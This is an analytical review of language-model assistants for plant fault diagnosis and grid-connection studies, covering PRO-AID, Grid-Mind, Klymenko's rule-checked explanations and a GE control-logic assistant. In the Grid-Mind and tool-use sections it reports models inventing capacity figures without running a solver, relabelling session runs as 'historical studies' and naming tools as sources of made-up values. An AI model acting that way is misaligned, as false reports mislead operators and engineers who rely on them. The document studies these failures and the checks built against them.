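| Heater temperature | 26.65°C | about 90°C | Heaters not at the required power level |
| Flow in the first circuit | 0.127 kg/s | 0.128 kg/s | Pumps operating correctly |

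GPT-4o copied the numbers correctly but misinterpreted the comparison. An idle loop is supposed to be cold, and the forecast described a state that nobody had yet tried to reach. GPT-4o treated the difference as a shortfall and suggested "inadequate heat transfer" from the first circuit to the second. An operator who believed this might look for a fault in a healthy heat exchanger.

The forecast had a problem that the reply does not mention. In the first heat exchanger, the twin predicts that the hot stream will cool from 37.48°C to 29.34°C at 0.1275 kg/s and the cold stream will warm from 28.08°C to 34.48°C at 0.1228 kg/s. If both streams are water, the hot side loses about 4.3 kW while the cold side gains only 3.3 kW. A heat balance like PRO-AID's would have shown this 1 kW residual. By the third circuit only 2.5 kW remains, and 45% of that is 1.1 kW, well short of the 1.89 kW the operator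 wanted.

GPT-4o concluded that the loop could safely meet the demand. This was probably right, because Lim and colleagues report that the twin's figure for electric power was 42% too low. But the evidence in the prompt suggested the opposite, and the prompt included no error figures for the twin that could have explained the conflict. The twin also predicted temperatures 2 to 4°C too low, which makes the margin below a temperature limit look larger than it is. The researchers nevertheless call this a conservative bias that improves safety margins.

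The researchers judged the advice themselves. They praise GPT-4o for recommending steps of 5% with 30-second holds and for explaining why power was zero despite a voltage of 35.78 V and a current of 0.72 A. But the printed reply recommends only a gradual adjustment of the rod and doesn't mention voltage or current. The missing details may come from other runs. If so, the advice varied between runs in ways that matter to an operator.

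Lim and colleagues also report that GPT-4o flagged impossible readings that they injected, such as negative flow rates. They do not say how many trials they ran or how many such readings it missed. They did not compare the assistant with a version that lacked the twin's forecast, and no operators tried the assistant.

### Raw readings, summaries or both

The Texas A&M prompt gave one current value per sensor, but many faults show up only as a change over time. A model that looks for faults itself therefore needs history, and the designer must decide how to present it. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, using a simulated building cooling system. Their simulator produced hourly values for nine sensors over ten days, with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters.

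For each hour, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had to decide whether the latest readings were abnormal compared with the hours before. It received either a table of raw readings, a set of statistics for each sensor (such as the mean, spread and trend), or both. Some versions added a sample of healthy data, which made little difference. The researchers ranked the results by F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of faulty hours that raised an alarm:

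$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Model with both | 0.72–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Model with raw readings | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Simple statistical rules | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Always answering "fault" (calculated) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

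Lee and colleagues conclude that models work best with summarised input. The last row, which is not in their paper, gives a reason for doubt. The simple rules caught every faulty hour with precision equal to their accuracy, which is possible only if about 73% of the hours were faulty and the rules also raised an alarm in practically every healthy hour. The model given statistics did almost the same. The model given raw readings and a raw healthy sample had one of the lowest F1 scores but raised fewer false alarms, in a little over three-quarters of the healthy hours. The F1 score does not count healthy hours correctly left without an alarm, so the experiment is weak evidence that summaries help a model to tell a fault from normal running.

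In one of the printed false alarms, the model misused a correct number. It said an airflow of 1,000 was well above the previous maximum, but in the same sentence it gave that maximum as 1,000. It then suggested a faulty sensor or an operational fault. The researchers point out that an expert would expect high airflow when demand for cooling is high. A program could have caught the false comparison, but recognising that the airflow was normal requires knowledge of how the system runs.

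Naming the fault was harder. A single GPT-4o reached an F1 of only 0.56 to 0.58, even though the prompt described how each of the three faults affects the sensors. Three copies of GPT-4o, each responsible for one fault, scored 0.59. They caught more of the faults, but their accuracy was about 0.55, compared with 0.67 to 0.69 for the single copy. Freeman and colleagues found a much larger benefit from dividing the work when a language model judged the answers.

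Lee and colleagues also tried adding the correct answers from earlier rounds to later prompts. Accuracy fell over the first rounds, and most versions kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period. One version of GPT-4o recovered during that period but then missed the next fault. Both models are old as of late 2026, and the study included no models built for extended reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

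Later work still converts signals into summaries, partly for practical reasons. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long series of numbers are too long for a practical prompt and that models handle them poorly. Its summaries also cover relationships between signals, such as a lost correlation between two that normally move together, which separate statistics for each sensor leave out. In the pump example, separate averages for flow and motor current would not show whether the two fell together, so they could not distinguish a real loss of flow from a drifting meter.

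### A capacity figure that no simulation produced

A designer can let the model request calculations instead of choosing the data in advance. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes such an assistant for electricity-grid planning. The assistant checks whether a new generator or load can connect at a particular bus, a point where power lines and equipment meet, without pushing voltages or line loadings past their limits. The language model chooses among 11 tools and can make up to five rounds of calls before it answers. Established solvers calculate the power flows, and a fixed program compares the results with the limits, so the model does not decide whether to approve or reject the connection.

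One tool finds the largest connection a bus can accept. It tests the middle of a range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Nine rounds narrow a range of 0 to 500 MW to a width of $500/2^9$, or just under 1 MW.

During development, someone asked DeepSeek-R1 for the maximum load at bus 14 of a standard 118-bus test network. The model answered about 127 MW without running the available solver, which gave 3.9 MW. Shamseldein also saw models invent details of limit violations when users asked about earlier results, and present runs from the same session as "historical studies".

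Grid-Mind now has three layers of defence against invented numbers.

The prompt forbids the model from stating specific values for grid equipment unless they came from a tool in the current conversation or from a well-known standard. This applies to every question, but it works only if the model follows the rule.

**Forced solver calls.** Before the model receives a question, a fixed program checks whether the question is about the capacity of a named bus or the best bus to connect to. If so, the program asks the user for the type of generator or load if it is missing, then runs the capacity search itself. The model cannot skip the solver on these questions, but an unusual wording, such as "could bus 14 take a steelworks?", might not match the program's patterns.

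Another program searches the finished reply for phrases such as "capacity is" followed by a number. If it finds one and no analytical tool ran while the model prepared the reply, the program adds a warning but leaves the number on the screen. It does not trace individual numbers to their source, so if the model runs a power-flow calculation and the reply then includes a made-up capacity of 127 MW, the program adds no warning.

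### What the tests of Grid-Mind's defences found

Shamseldein tested the second and third layers by switching both off together. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered eight capacity questions, and V3 also answered two others. With or without the two layers, both models used the solver for every capacity question, and the scan found no invented numbers. The test therefore shows no reduction in fabrication, but DeepSeek-R1's average time fell from 94 seconds to 28 with the layers on.

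The test does not show that the problem has gone away. With no failures in eight questions, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The scan was also used to count failures, so it would have missed an invented number in a phrase it does not recognise. Shamseldein did not test the instructions separately, so they may have prevented the original error from recurring, or the eight questions may not have provoked it.

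A different rule in Grid-Mind has better evidence. When a request lacks the bus, the size or the type of connection, a fixed program now asks for the missing detail instead of leaving the decision to the model. On 15 incomplete requests, the assistant's success rate rose from 13% to 100%. The same requests had exposed the weakness, so the rule might do less well on new ones.

On a benchmark of 50 requests, the assistant with DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, 84% of the time. Most of its mistakes came from asking for details it did not need. In a small trial, GPT-4o asked for more confirmation on all eight complete requests and never ran a study. These scores measure tool choice, not the accuracy of the results, which Shamseldein has not yet compared with a power company's own studies.

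### The choices that remain with the model

Models give correct numerical answers much more often when they have access to a solver. In *PS-HalluBench* (2026), ten models without tools answered 39% of 200 power-system questions correctly. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, tested GPT-6.1 sol on 519 grid tasks. It answered 48% correctly without tools and about 96% when it could write and run its own calculations.

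A checking program can also compare the model's answer with the supplied data. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, sets the rule that a system should report a number only if it came from a tool, can be verified and appears faithfully in the answer. Otherwise the system should report that it failed. The rule doesn't cover the conclusions a model draws from the numbers, so GPT-4o could misread an idle loop in its start-up advice and still pass.

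The rule also needs software to enforce it, because models often skip tools even when told to use them. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool, in fields such as finance and medicine. The models failed to make the necessary call in 12% to 29% of cases. Two small models outside the main ranking made no valid calls, though a software fault may explain this for one of them. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source of plausible values. Models can also repeat a tool's errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models repeated plausible but false results from a code-running tool 35.5% of the time.

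A model that calls the solver can still run the wrong study. Huang and colleagues therefore replayed the tool calls of their own system, Grid Studio, to check that it had run the required type of study on exactly the required grid state. It passed on 516 of the 519 tasks, although the developers had extended its tools to cover studies that the benchmarks needed. This check depends on each task specifying the grid state and the study, whereas an operator who asks why a pump is losing flow specifies neither, so the model has to choose what to examine.

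*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models choose which simulations to run. The test network had 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous line or transformer outages, and a model could simulate only 80 of them before reporting 20 as the worst. GPT-5.5 had simulated every pair it reported, but on average it found only 30% of the true worst 20. A simple rule that picked the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. An engineer who checked GPT-5.5's report against the solver's log would find every entry supported, but would not learn that, on average, 14 of the worst 20 pairs were missing.

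## Six automatic checks on each explanation

Grid-Mind only adds a warning to a suspect number. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built a stricter system and tested it on simulated readings from a tank and a heated vessel. Conventional software decides why a reading has changed, and a language model on a local computer then explains the decision in two or three sentences. If the explanation breaks any of six rules, the operator sees prewritten text instead.

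The software chooses among three causes that call for different responses. If the tank level really fell, operators have to deal with the process. If the level sensor is failing, a technician has to repair it. If the fault is in the data path, meaning the networks and software between the sensor and the screen, the tank and sensor are fine, but the operator should distrust the affected readings. Such a fault can lose a value, replace it with zero or resend old values.

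### How the detectors choose a cause

Klymenko describes the detectors in an earlier paper, *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026). They can work from a single sensor's readings. After one of their tests fires, the software collects 40 more readings, one per second in the simulations, then checks a fixed list of patterns in order until one matches. Missing values, out-of-range values or a stretch that exactly repeats earlier readings point to the data path. A frozen value or growing noise points to the instrument.

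Changes in level are harder to attribute, because a real change in the tank and a shift in the sensor can produce identical readings. The detectors distinguish them by how fast the level can physically move. In the simulated tank, the pump can move the level by at most 0.15σ per reading, or 0.75σ over five readings, where σ is the sensor's normal noise. The software adds a margin of 2.4σ for noise. A jump of more than 3.15σ within five readings is therefore too fast for the process, and the detectors attribute it to the instrument. When Klymenko removed this test, correct attribution of sudden sensor shifts fell from 99.1% to zero.

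A slow drift never crosses that limit. Klymenko proves that a drifting sensor and a real trend of the same slope give statistically identical readings, so no test on one sensor can tell them apart. In the simulations, the detectors attributed only 2 of 207 drifts to the instrument and 176 to the process. With a second sensor that measured the rate of change, they attributed 198 of 213 correctly. The one-sensor version reports "undetermined" if the level is still moving after 240 readings, but it reports a process change if the level has settled. Klymenko writes that any method naming a confident cause in such cases "is guessing", which also applies to the 176 drifts that the detectors attributed to the process.

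### The six rules

For each incident, the model receives a list of facts: the sensor and its range, its normal noise, the decided cause, the tests that fired, a few lines of evidence and the times. It also receives eight permitted next checks, two for each cause and two for "undetermined". The model must reply in JSON with three fields named `cause`, `explanation` and `next_check`. A program then applies these rules:

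| Rule | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | The reply is one JSON object with the three text fields | All of the content |
| 2. Cause | The `cause` field names the cause the detectors decided | Whether the detectors were right |
| 3. Numbers | Every number in the explanation matches a number in the facts | Whether the number has the right meaning |
| 4. Next check | The `next_check` field holds a permitted check for the decided cause | Actions suggested in the explanation itself |
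| 5. No contradiction | No sentence asserts another cause, judged by a list of phrases, unless it negates it | Wordings missing from the list |
| 6. Length | The explanation has at most 80 words | Whether it mentions the evidence |

Rule 5 has an exception for undetermined cases, where the explanation may name the process and the instrument as possibilities.

The third rule allows rounding. If the model writes a number $x$ with $d$ decimal places, the program looks for a number $a$ in the facts that satisfies

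$$|x-a|\le \tfrac12\cdot 10^{-d}$$

Suppose one line of evidence gives a jump of 7.43σ. The number 7.4 passes because it differs by 0.03, which is within the limit of 0.05, while 7.5 differs by 0.07 and fails. The number 7 also passes, since the limit for whole numbers is 0.5. The more numbers the facts contain, the more likely an invented whole number is to match one of them by chance.

The formula ignores units and does no arithmetic. On the simulated tank, σ is 0.5 cm, so a jump of 7.43σ is about 3.7 cm. If the model wrote "the level jumped 7.43 cm", the number would pass even though it is twice the true value. A correct conversion to 3.7 cm would fail unless 3.7 appeared elsewhere in the facts.

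### The template and what holds by construction

If a reply breaks any rule, or the call to the model fails, the operator sees a template. It contains the decided cause and its meaning, the first two lines of evidence, the times and the first permitted check. With $F$ for the facts, $r$ for the model's reply and $T(F)$ for the template, the text on the screen is

$$E(F,r)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \text{ passes all six rules}\\ T(F) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

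Klymenko wrote the template to pass all six rules and confirmed this with a software test for every cause. The displayed text therefore always passes them, whatever the model writes. If a plant installs a different model or changes the prompt, engineers don't have to measure how often the new model follows the rules before relying on it.

This guarantee is "by construction" because it follows from the program's logic and needs no test results. Under the rules as written, the operator always sees the cause the detectors gave, numbers that appear somewhere in the facts, and a next check from the approved list. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the sentences describe the evidence correctly, which only a reader can judge.

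### Tests on 260 incidents

For the test, Klymenko drew 20 incidents for each of 13 kinds of fault, or 260 in all. Four open-weight models, running on one graphics card, each generated one explanation per incident. One model did this twice, once in each of two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations.

| Model | Accepted | Quoting a measurement | Median length | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
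| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 260 | 14% | 11 words | 0.23 s |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, first framework | 260 | 15% | 14 words | 0.47 s |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, second framework | 260 | 15% | 14 words | 0.46 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 256 | 45% | 27 words | 0.61 s |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 260 | 65% | 30 words | 14.7 s |

Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. The other four, all from Mistral, lacked the closing brace of the JSON object. No reply named the wrong cause, contained an unsupported number or chose a check for another cause, so the rules blocked no false statements in this test.

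The model could pass easily because the prompt stated the rules and supplied the cause. It only had to copy the cause and pick one of two suitable checks. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a maintenance system that makes a more informative comparison. Its model assigns the equipment a condition such as "Needs Attention", and a separate program applies explicit rules to the same records. A mismatch between the two results can expose a mistake in the model's reasoning.

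Acceptance rates also depend on how strict the rules are. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) applied four rules to explanations of credit-card recommendations and rejected 80.3% of the claims by GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some rejected claims were true, such as one that gave a figure as 2400.0 when the evidence had 2400.00. After the models had one chance to correct themselves, most of the remaining failures came from a rule that each type of claim must cite a particular type of evidence. Neither these rejection rates nor Klymenko's acceptance rate of 99.7% shows how much of the text was true.

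VERITYGATE removes rejected claims and shows the rest. GPT-4o-mini had no acceptable claims left in 24.7% of cases, even after a chance to correct itself. Replacing the whole text with Klymenko's template avoids these blank explanations. It also avoids showing a claim without the sentence that qualified it.

### The models' own diagnoses

Klymenko also asked the models to find the cause themselves, without seeing the detectors' verdict. In one version the models received the detectors' evidence, and in the other they received only 21 to 80 readings from around the event. Tests on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant have instead examined models that see a tool's verdict and may overrule it.

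| Method | Correct from the evidence | Correct from raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 52.3% | 41.2% |
| Always answering "instrument" (calculated) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Detectors | – | 90.0% |

Given raw readings, Llama and the smaller Qwen answered "instrument" for all but one or two of the 260 incidents, so they scored no better than a program that always gives that answer. Mistral answered "undetermined" 190 times. The largest model used the full range of causes but scored less than three percentage points higher than the program that always answers "instrument".

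Evidence helped every model, but most did badly on data-path faults. The detectors identified all 100, while the models identified between 20 and 57, often attributing missing or out-of-range values to the instrument. That attribution is plausible, since a broken sensor can also stop reporting. The benchmark assigns all such values to the data path, so part of the gap may reflect this convention, although the prompt did define each cause.

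The comparison also favours the detectors because Klymenko designed both them and the benchmark, and because they are calibrated on 600 earlier readings that the models were not given. Even so, replacing the detectors' verdicts with the models' would have introduced more errors than it corrected. The smaller Qwen, the best of the four models, found the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but gave a different answer in 89 of the 234 that they got right.

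### Errors that passed the rules

In those 26 incidents, every accepted explanation repeated the detectors' wrong decision, as the second rule requires. Twenty were instrument faults, probably mostly slow drifts, because the sample contained 20 drifts and the detectors almost never classify drifts as instrument faults. For these faults, the operator would read that the tank level had really changed and would get a next check meant for a process change.

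The rules can also block a justified doubt about a sensor. If the model replied that a sensor might be drifting and chose a sensor check, the fourth rule would reject the reply, and the template would repeat that the process had changed. A sentence about possible drift might also fail the fifth rule. A fixed line in the evidence could warn operators that readings from one sensor are not enough to distinguish drift from a real trend, but the fifth rule would then need another exception to let the model repeat the warning.

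False alarms also lead to wrong explanations, and these can pass all six rules. The 260 incidents included no false alarms, because Klymenko chose them from injected faults that the detectors had flagged. When faults were injected into recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the detectors raised 3.6 false alarms per hour of data from one sensor, or about 86 a day.

Other errors came from the models. Klymenko read 50 accepted explanations, ten from each run, and judged four unfaithful to the evidence, all from the smaller Qwen. Three described growing noise as a bias, meaning a constant offset, and the fourth described a sudden step as "bias or drift". Each named the same instrument as the detectors but gave a technician the wrong fault to look for. Klymenko suggests a rule that checks the kind of fault as well as the cause, which would work only where the evidence identifies the kind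 of fault.

Two more explanations gave 40 seconds as the time a value had been stuck, but it was the time between the first alarm and the decision. The detectors normally wait that long whatever the fault, so an operator could read the same figure whether the value had been stuck for half a minute or three minutes. The number passed the check because it was in the facts given to the model. Leaving it out of those facts and having software add it to the screen would prevent this particular error.

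Misused numbers are common where software checks only that a number exists. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check for whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. *NumTrace* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI financial analysts, which rarely miscopied a number but might report one investor's 256 shares as a whole group's holding.

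Stricter checks are possible, but they certify fewer numbers. A program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compares the words around a number with its source. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. However, it certified only 23% of the numbers they had labelled, and most of the others were traceable too. In a control room, a rule this strict would replace many sound explanations with the template.

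*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the model tag each number with a record of its meaning, date and unit. The display marks the number as verified only if it matches that record. For the stuck value, an operator could follow the tag to a record labelled "time from alarm to decision" and might notice the mistake. The 40 seconds would still be marked as verified, because the program compares the number with the record and does not check the surrounding sentence.

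Klymenko noted the two misused numbers but did not count them as unfaithful, and treated eight other explanations the same way. Seven of those eight named one kind of data corruption where the evidence listed three possibilities, and the other called an undetermined case a sensor issue. The larger Qwen also listed every possible instrument fault for a single step, which Klymenko counted as an unsupported claim but not as unfaithful. If "faithful" means claiming nothing beyond the evidence, all 11 explanations are unfaithful, which raises the total from 4 to 15 of 50.

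### What the counts can prove

No reply in 1,300 named the wrong cause, but a low error rate could produce the same result by luck. If each reply has a probability $p$ of an error, independently of the others, the probability of no errors in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

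Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule of three to surgeons whose records showed no complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). For 1,300 replies, it gives an upper limit of about 0.23%. At 100 explanations a day, that would still allow about one wrong cause every four days.

The true limit is higher because the replies are not independent. They cover only 260 incidents, each explained five times, and the two Qwen runs produced identical text for 206 of them. A plant would also normally install only one model, and the evidence for any single model is 260 replies without an error, which gives a limit of about 1.2%. The 260 incidents include only 13 kinds of fault, and the error rate could be much higher for other kinds.

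The exact rate hardly matters for rule 2, since the program would replace any reply that named the wrong cause. Sample size matters more for errors that the rules cannot detect, which someone has to find by reading each explanation. As with GPT-4's answers at Argonne, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 trials without a failure. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995, according to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with code written by language models, where 2,000 attempts typically contain no failure, but a count of zero does not show what the failure rate is.

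Klymenko's 50 readings did contain failures, so the rule of three does not apply to the total. The usual textbook formula puts the true rate behind 4 failures in 50 between 0.5% and 15.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small samples, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval:

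$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0.08$ and $n=50$, the interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The stricter count of 15 in 50 gives 19% to 44%, so the definition matters as much as sampling error.

Results for individual models are less certain still. The smaller Qwen had 4 unfaithful explanations in 20, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42% if the 20 are independent. Each of the other three models had none in 10, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, so the sample can't show that any of them fails less often than once in five explanations.

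These ranges also don't account for rating errors. Klymenko was the only rater and had built the system. In Gupta's study, three independent raters checked whether claims used only names and numbers from the evidence, and pairs of raters agreed just 74% of the time on average. No operators took part in Klymenko's study, so nobody measured whether the explanations led to better or faster decisions. The four models are small and at least two years old, and stronger ones may describe the evidence more accurately.

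### When the model server fails

Klymenko simulated four kinds of server failure, with ten incidents each, and the template appeared every time. The longest wait was 10.3 seconds, when the server did not respond and the software tried three times before giving up. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (Klymenko, 2026) describes the software layer that limits these retries and reports that both frameworks can pass on a cut-off reply as if it were complete. The first of the six rules would normally catch such a reply here, because the JSON object would lack its closing brace.

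The 10.3 seconds depended on a limit of three seconds per attempt. The larger Qwen had a median response time of 14.7 seconds, so that limit would usually cut it off even when the server was working normally. In the main experiment, Klymenko allowed 120 seconds per attempt and 300 seconds in all, so an operator could wait five minutes for the template. Klymenko suggests showing the template at once and replacing it if an acceptable explanation arrives. This removes the wait, but an operator may already be acting on the template when the text changes.

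### When the template alone would serve

If the template is good enough to show first, a plant may not need the generated text. The template always includes two lines of evidence, but the models quoted a measurement in only 14% to 65% of their explanations. Eight of the ten Llama explanations that Klymenko read only restated what the cause means, which the template also does. Neither Klymenko nor Gupta compared generated explanations with a template, so their results give no reason to prefer the model's wording.

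An engineer can also improve a template in ways that the rules don't allow the model to improve its explanations. Software can convert 7.43σ to centimetres and fill the slots in "The level reading jumped 3.7 cm in five seconds, faster than the pump can move it. Check the sensor." Because there are only four possible verdicts and a short list of fault patterns, someone could write and review every such sentence before the system is used.

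A fair comparison would test what operators do after reading each version, because asking which text reads better can mislead. When Gupta had GPT-4o choose between checked explanations and ones written without the detailed evidence, its choices favored those without the evidence on average for all three models. It also chose the first text shown in 83% of calls.

A template is enough when the causes are few, each message needs the same information and nobody asks follow-up questions. A language model is more useful when an operator asks how an alarm relates to last week's maintenance, or needs one account of 30 alarms that arrived together. Klymenko's system does neither. Both tasks would need a much longer list of facts, which would make an invented number more likely to match an entry by chance and create more ways to use a real number in the wrong role.

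## A control-logic assistant at two gas power plants

When an operator asks what could have tripped a gas turbine, the answer lies in a control program with tens of thousands of parts. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that searches this program and explains what it finds. Fu and Gabriel work for GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their controllers. The assistant is in operational use at two gas power plants, where engineers consult it after trips and when investigating alarms. Site policies forbid sending plant data outside, so the language model runs on a single server at the plant.

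Argonne's PRO-AID grounds its explanations in equations for heat and flow, while this assistant uses control logic, which people wrote and a program can read exactly. The logic can show what the controller will do under given conditions, but finding out which conditions occurred requires recorded data.

### Tracing a trip backwards

A gas-turbine controller runs through its logic every few tens of milliseconds. The logic consists of function blocks that each do one small job, such as comparing two numbers, timing a delay or combining several yes-or-no conditions. Named signals carry the output of one block to the inputs of others. Some outputs are protection signals, and the controller trips the turbine when one of them becomes true.

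An engineer traces what can make a protection signal true by finding the block that produces it, looking up that block's inputs, and repeating the search for each input. This can take a senior engineer hours. The paper's worked example starts from `L86CBPS_F_A`, which becomes true when a compressor bleed valve is not in its commanded position. Bleed valves vent air from the compressor into the exhaust, usually only while the turbine speeds up or slows down. According to Power Valves' *7FA Applications*, they protect the compressor from stall and surge, in which the airflow breaks down and can reverse.

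Going back from `L86CBPS_F_A`, the first two blocks only copy a signal from one name to another. The third, `RUNG_29`, applies the equation `(A+D)*~B*C`, where `+` means OR, `*` means AND and `~` means NOT. Its output is true when A or D is true, B is false and C is true. Input A reports that the valve's position differs from the command, while B and C describe the state of the turbine. D is the block's own output, fed back from the previous cycle. The effect shows over four cycles, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

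| Cycle | A | D | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valve in position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Valve out of position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Valve back in position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. B becomes true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers call this a latch. The fault signal stays on after the valve has returned to its place, so that a brief fault does not disappear before anyone sees it. D can keep the signal on but cannot start it, because D is true only if the signal was already on. An explanation that presented A and D as possible causes of the trip would match the equation but mislead the reader.

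### Building a graph from the engineering export

The assistant's evidence comes from ToolboxST, GE's engineering software for these controllers. ToolboxST can export a table called a Block Pin Report, with one row for each pin, meaning each input, output or constant of a block. The assistant's printed answer gives enough detail to reconstruct the main rows for `RUNG_29`:

| Pin | Usage | Connection |
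|---|---|---|
| A | Input | `90CB1.POS_CV_DH` |
| B | Input | `L14HS_CBV` |
| C | Input | `L14HT_CBV` |
| D | Input | `L86CB1PS_F` |
| EQN | Constant | `(A+D)*~B*C` |
| Output | Output | `L86CB1PS_F` |

A program that uses no language model converts these rows into a knowledge graph, a database of items (nodes) and the links between them. An input row becomes a link from a signal to a block, and an output row becomes a link from a block to a signal. The program stores each block's equation with the block as text. For one gas-turbine controller, 168,220 rows yield 28,189 blocks and 29,721 signals in under 10 seconds. The graph for all seven controllers at one site has 221,406 nodes and takes a laptop less than 30 seconds to build.

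When the control logic changes, the plant needs a new export and a new version of the graph. Keeping the versions separate lets an engineer trace any answer to one configuration. The paper describes no automatic check that the graph matches the program running in the controller, so if someone forgets the export, the assistant will explain logic that the plant no longer uses.

Some trips also bypass the function blocks. *Getting a better understanding of gas turbine control*, a thread on the engineering forum control.com, describes an example on a GE Mark VI controller. Pressing an emergency-stop button opens an electrical circuit and trips the turbine without going through the software. A graph of function blocks can include the signal that reports the button press, but not the circuit itself.

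### What the language model decides

A program first searches the operator's question for the name of a signal or block and for phrases such as "what drives" or "path between". If these are enough to determine what the operator wants, the program does not use a language model at this stage. Otherwise, the model chooses one of eight query types or marks the request as unsupported. Four of the types look up a block or signal and its immediate neighbours. The other four follow dependencies across several blocks, for example upstream to possible causes or downstream to effects.

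Fixed software then matches the names to the graph and runs the search written for that query type. A search goes at most 10 links deep and returns at most 150 nodes. Each step from one signal to the next takes two links, so a trace reaches back no more than five blocks. The software records whether a limit cut the search short.

The language model receives the results, including the equations and the signal on each pin, and writes the explanation. The screen also shows the retrieved graph, which the model cannot alter. The model can still choose the wrong query type or describe the graph wrongly, and the paper describes no check on the finished text comparable to Klymenko's six rules.

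The model also has to work out which inputs can affect the result, because the search follows every connected input. For instance, one of the conditions for starting Neo's turbine was `l3cp`, a permission from the plant's owner. The logic combined it through an OR with a constant set to true, so the permission had no effect. A backward search would list `l3cp` among the dependencies, and only someone who worked through the equation would see that it can be ignored.

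Fu and Gabriel considered a graph in which software could follow the logic inside each block without a language model. That design doubled the length of every path and complicated the search limits, so they kept the equations as text. A small program could still evaluate them. For example, three of the 16 combinations of `RUNG_29`'s four inputs make its output true. Giving the language model those three combinations would leave it less to work out.

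### Refusals and requests for detail

The assistant abstains when a request fits none of the eight query types. If a name is missing from the graph, it reports that it found nothing. If a short name belongs to several blocks, it lists where the name occurs and asks which one the operator means. On the controller in the tests, `RUNG_1` occurs in more than 150 places, so a system that picked one without asking would almost certainly describe the wrong block.

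No one has reported how often the assistant answers questions it should refuse or refuses questions it could answer. All 40 questions in the paper's benchmark belong to the supported types. The assistant also matches signal names strictly, so an operator who asks about "the bleed valve" instead of `L86CBPS_F_A` may get no answer until someone supplies the exact name.

Questions that the graph can only partly answer are harder to handle. Suppose an operator asks what drove `L86CBPS_F_A` true last night. The question contains a valid signal name and resembles a supported type, so the assistant would probably run an upstream search. The search would correctly list the possible causes without identifying which of them made the signal true that night.

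The assistant can read the plant's alarm server and its historian, the database that stores past readings, but it cannot write to the control system.

### A vision model and 6,979 pages of printout

The project did not start with the export. Engineers routinely exchange control logic as PDF printouts, and the one for this controller ran to 6,979 pages. The team turned each page into an image and had a vision model, a language model that also accepts pictures, list the blocks, signals, connections and equations on it. They later compared these lists with the graph built from the export. The first three rows of the table give precision, the share of extracted items that match the export, and the last gives the share of equations that match exactly:

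| Extracted item | Qwen 3.5, 100 pages | Qwen 3.5, all pages | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Signals | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Connections | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Equations | 75% | 36% | 4% |

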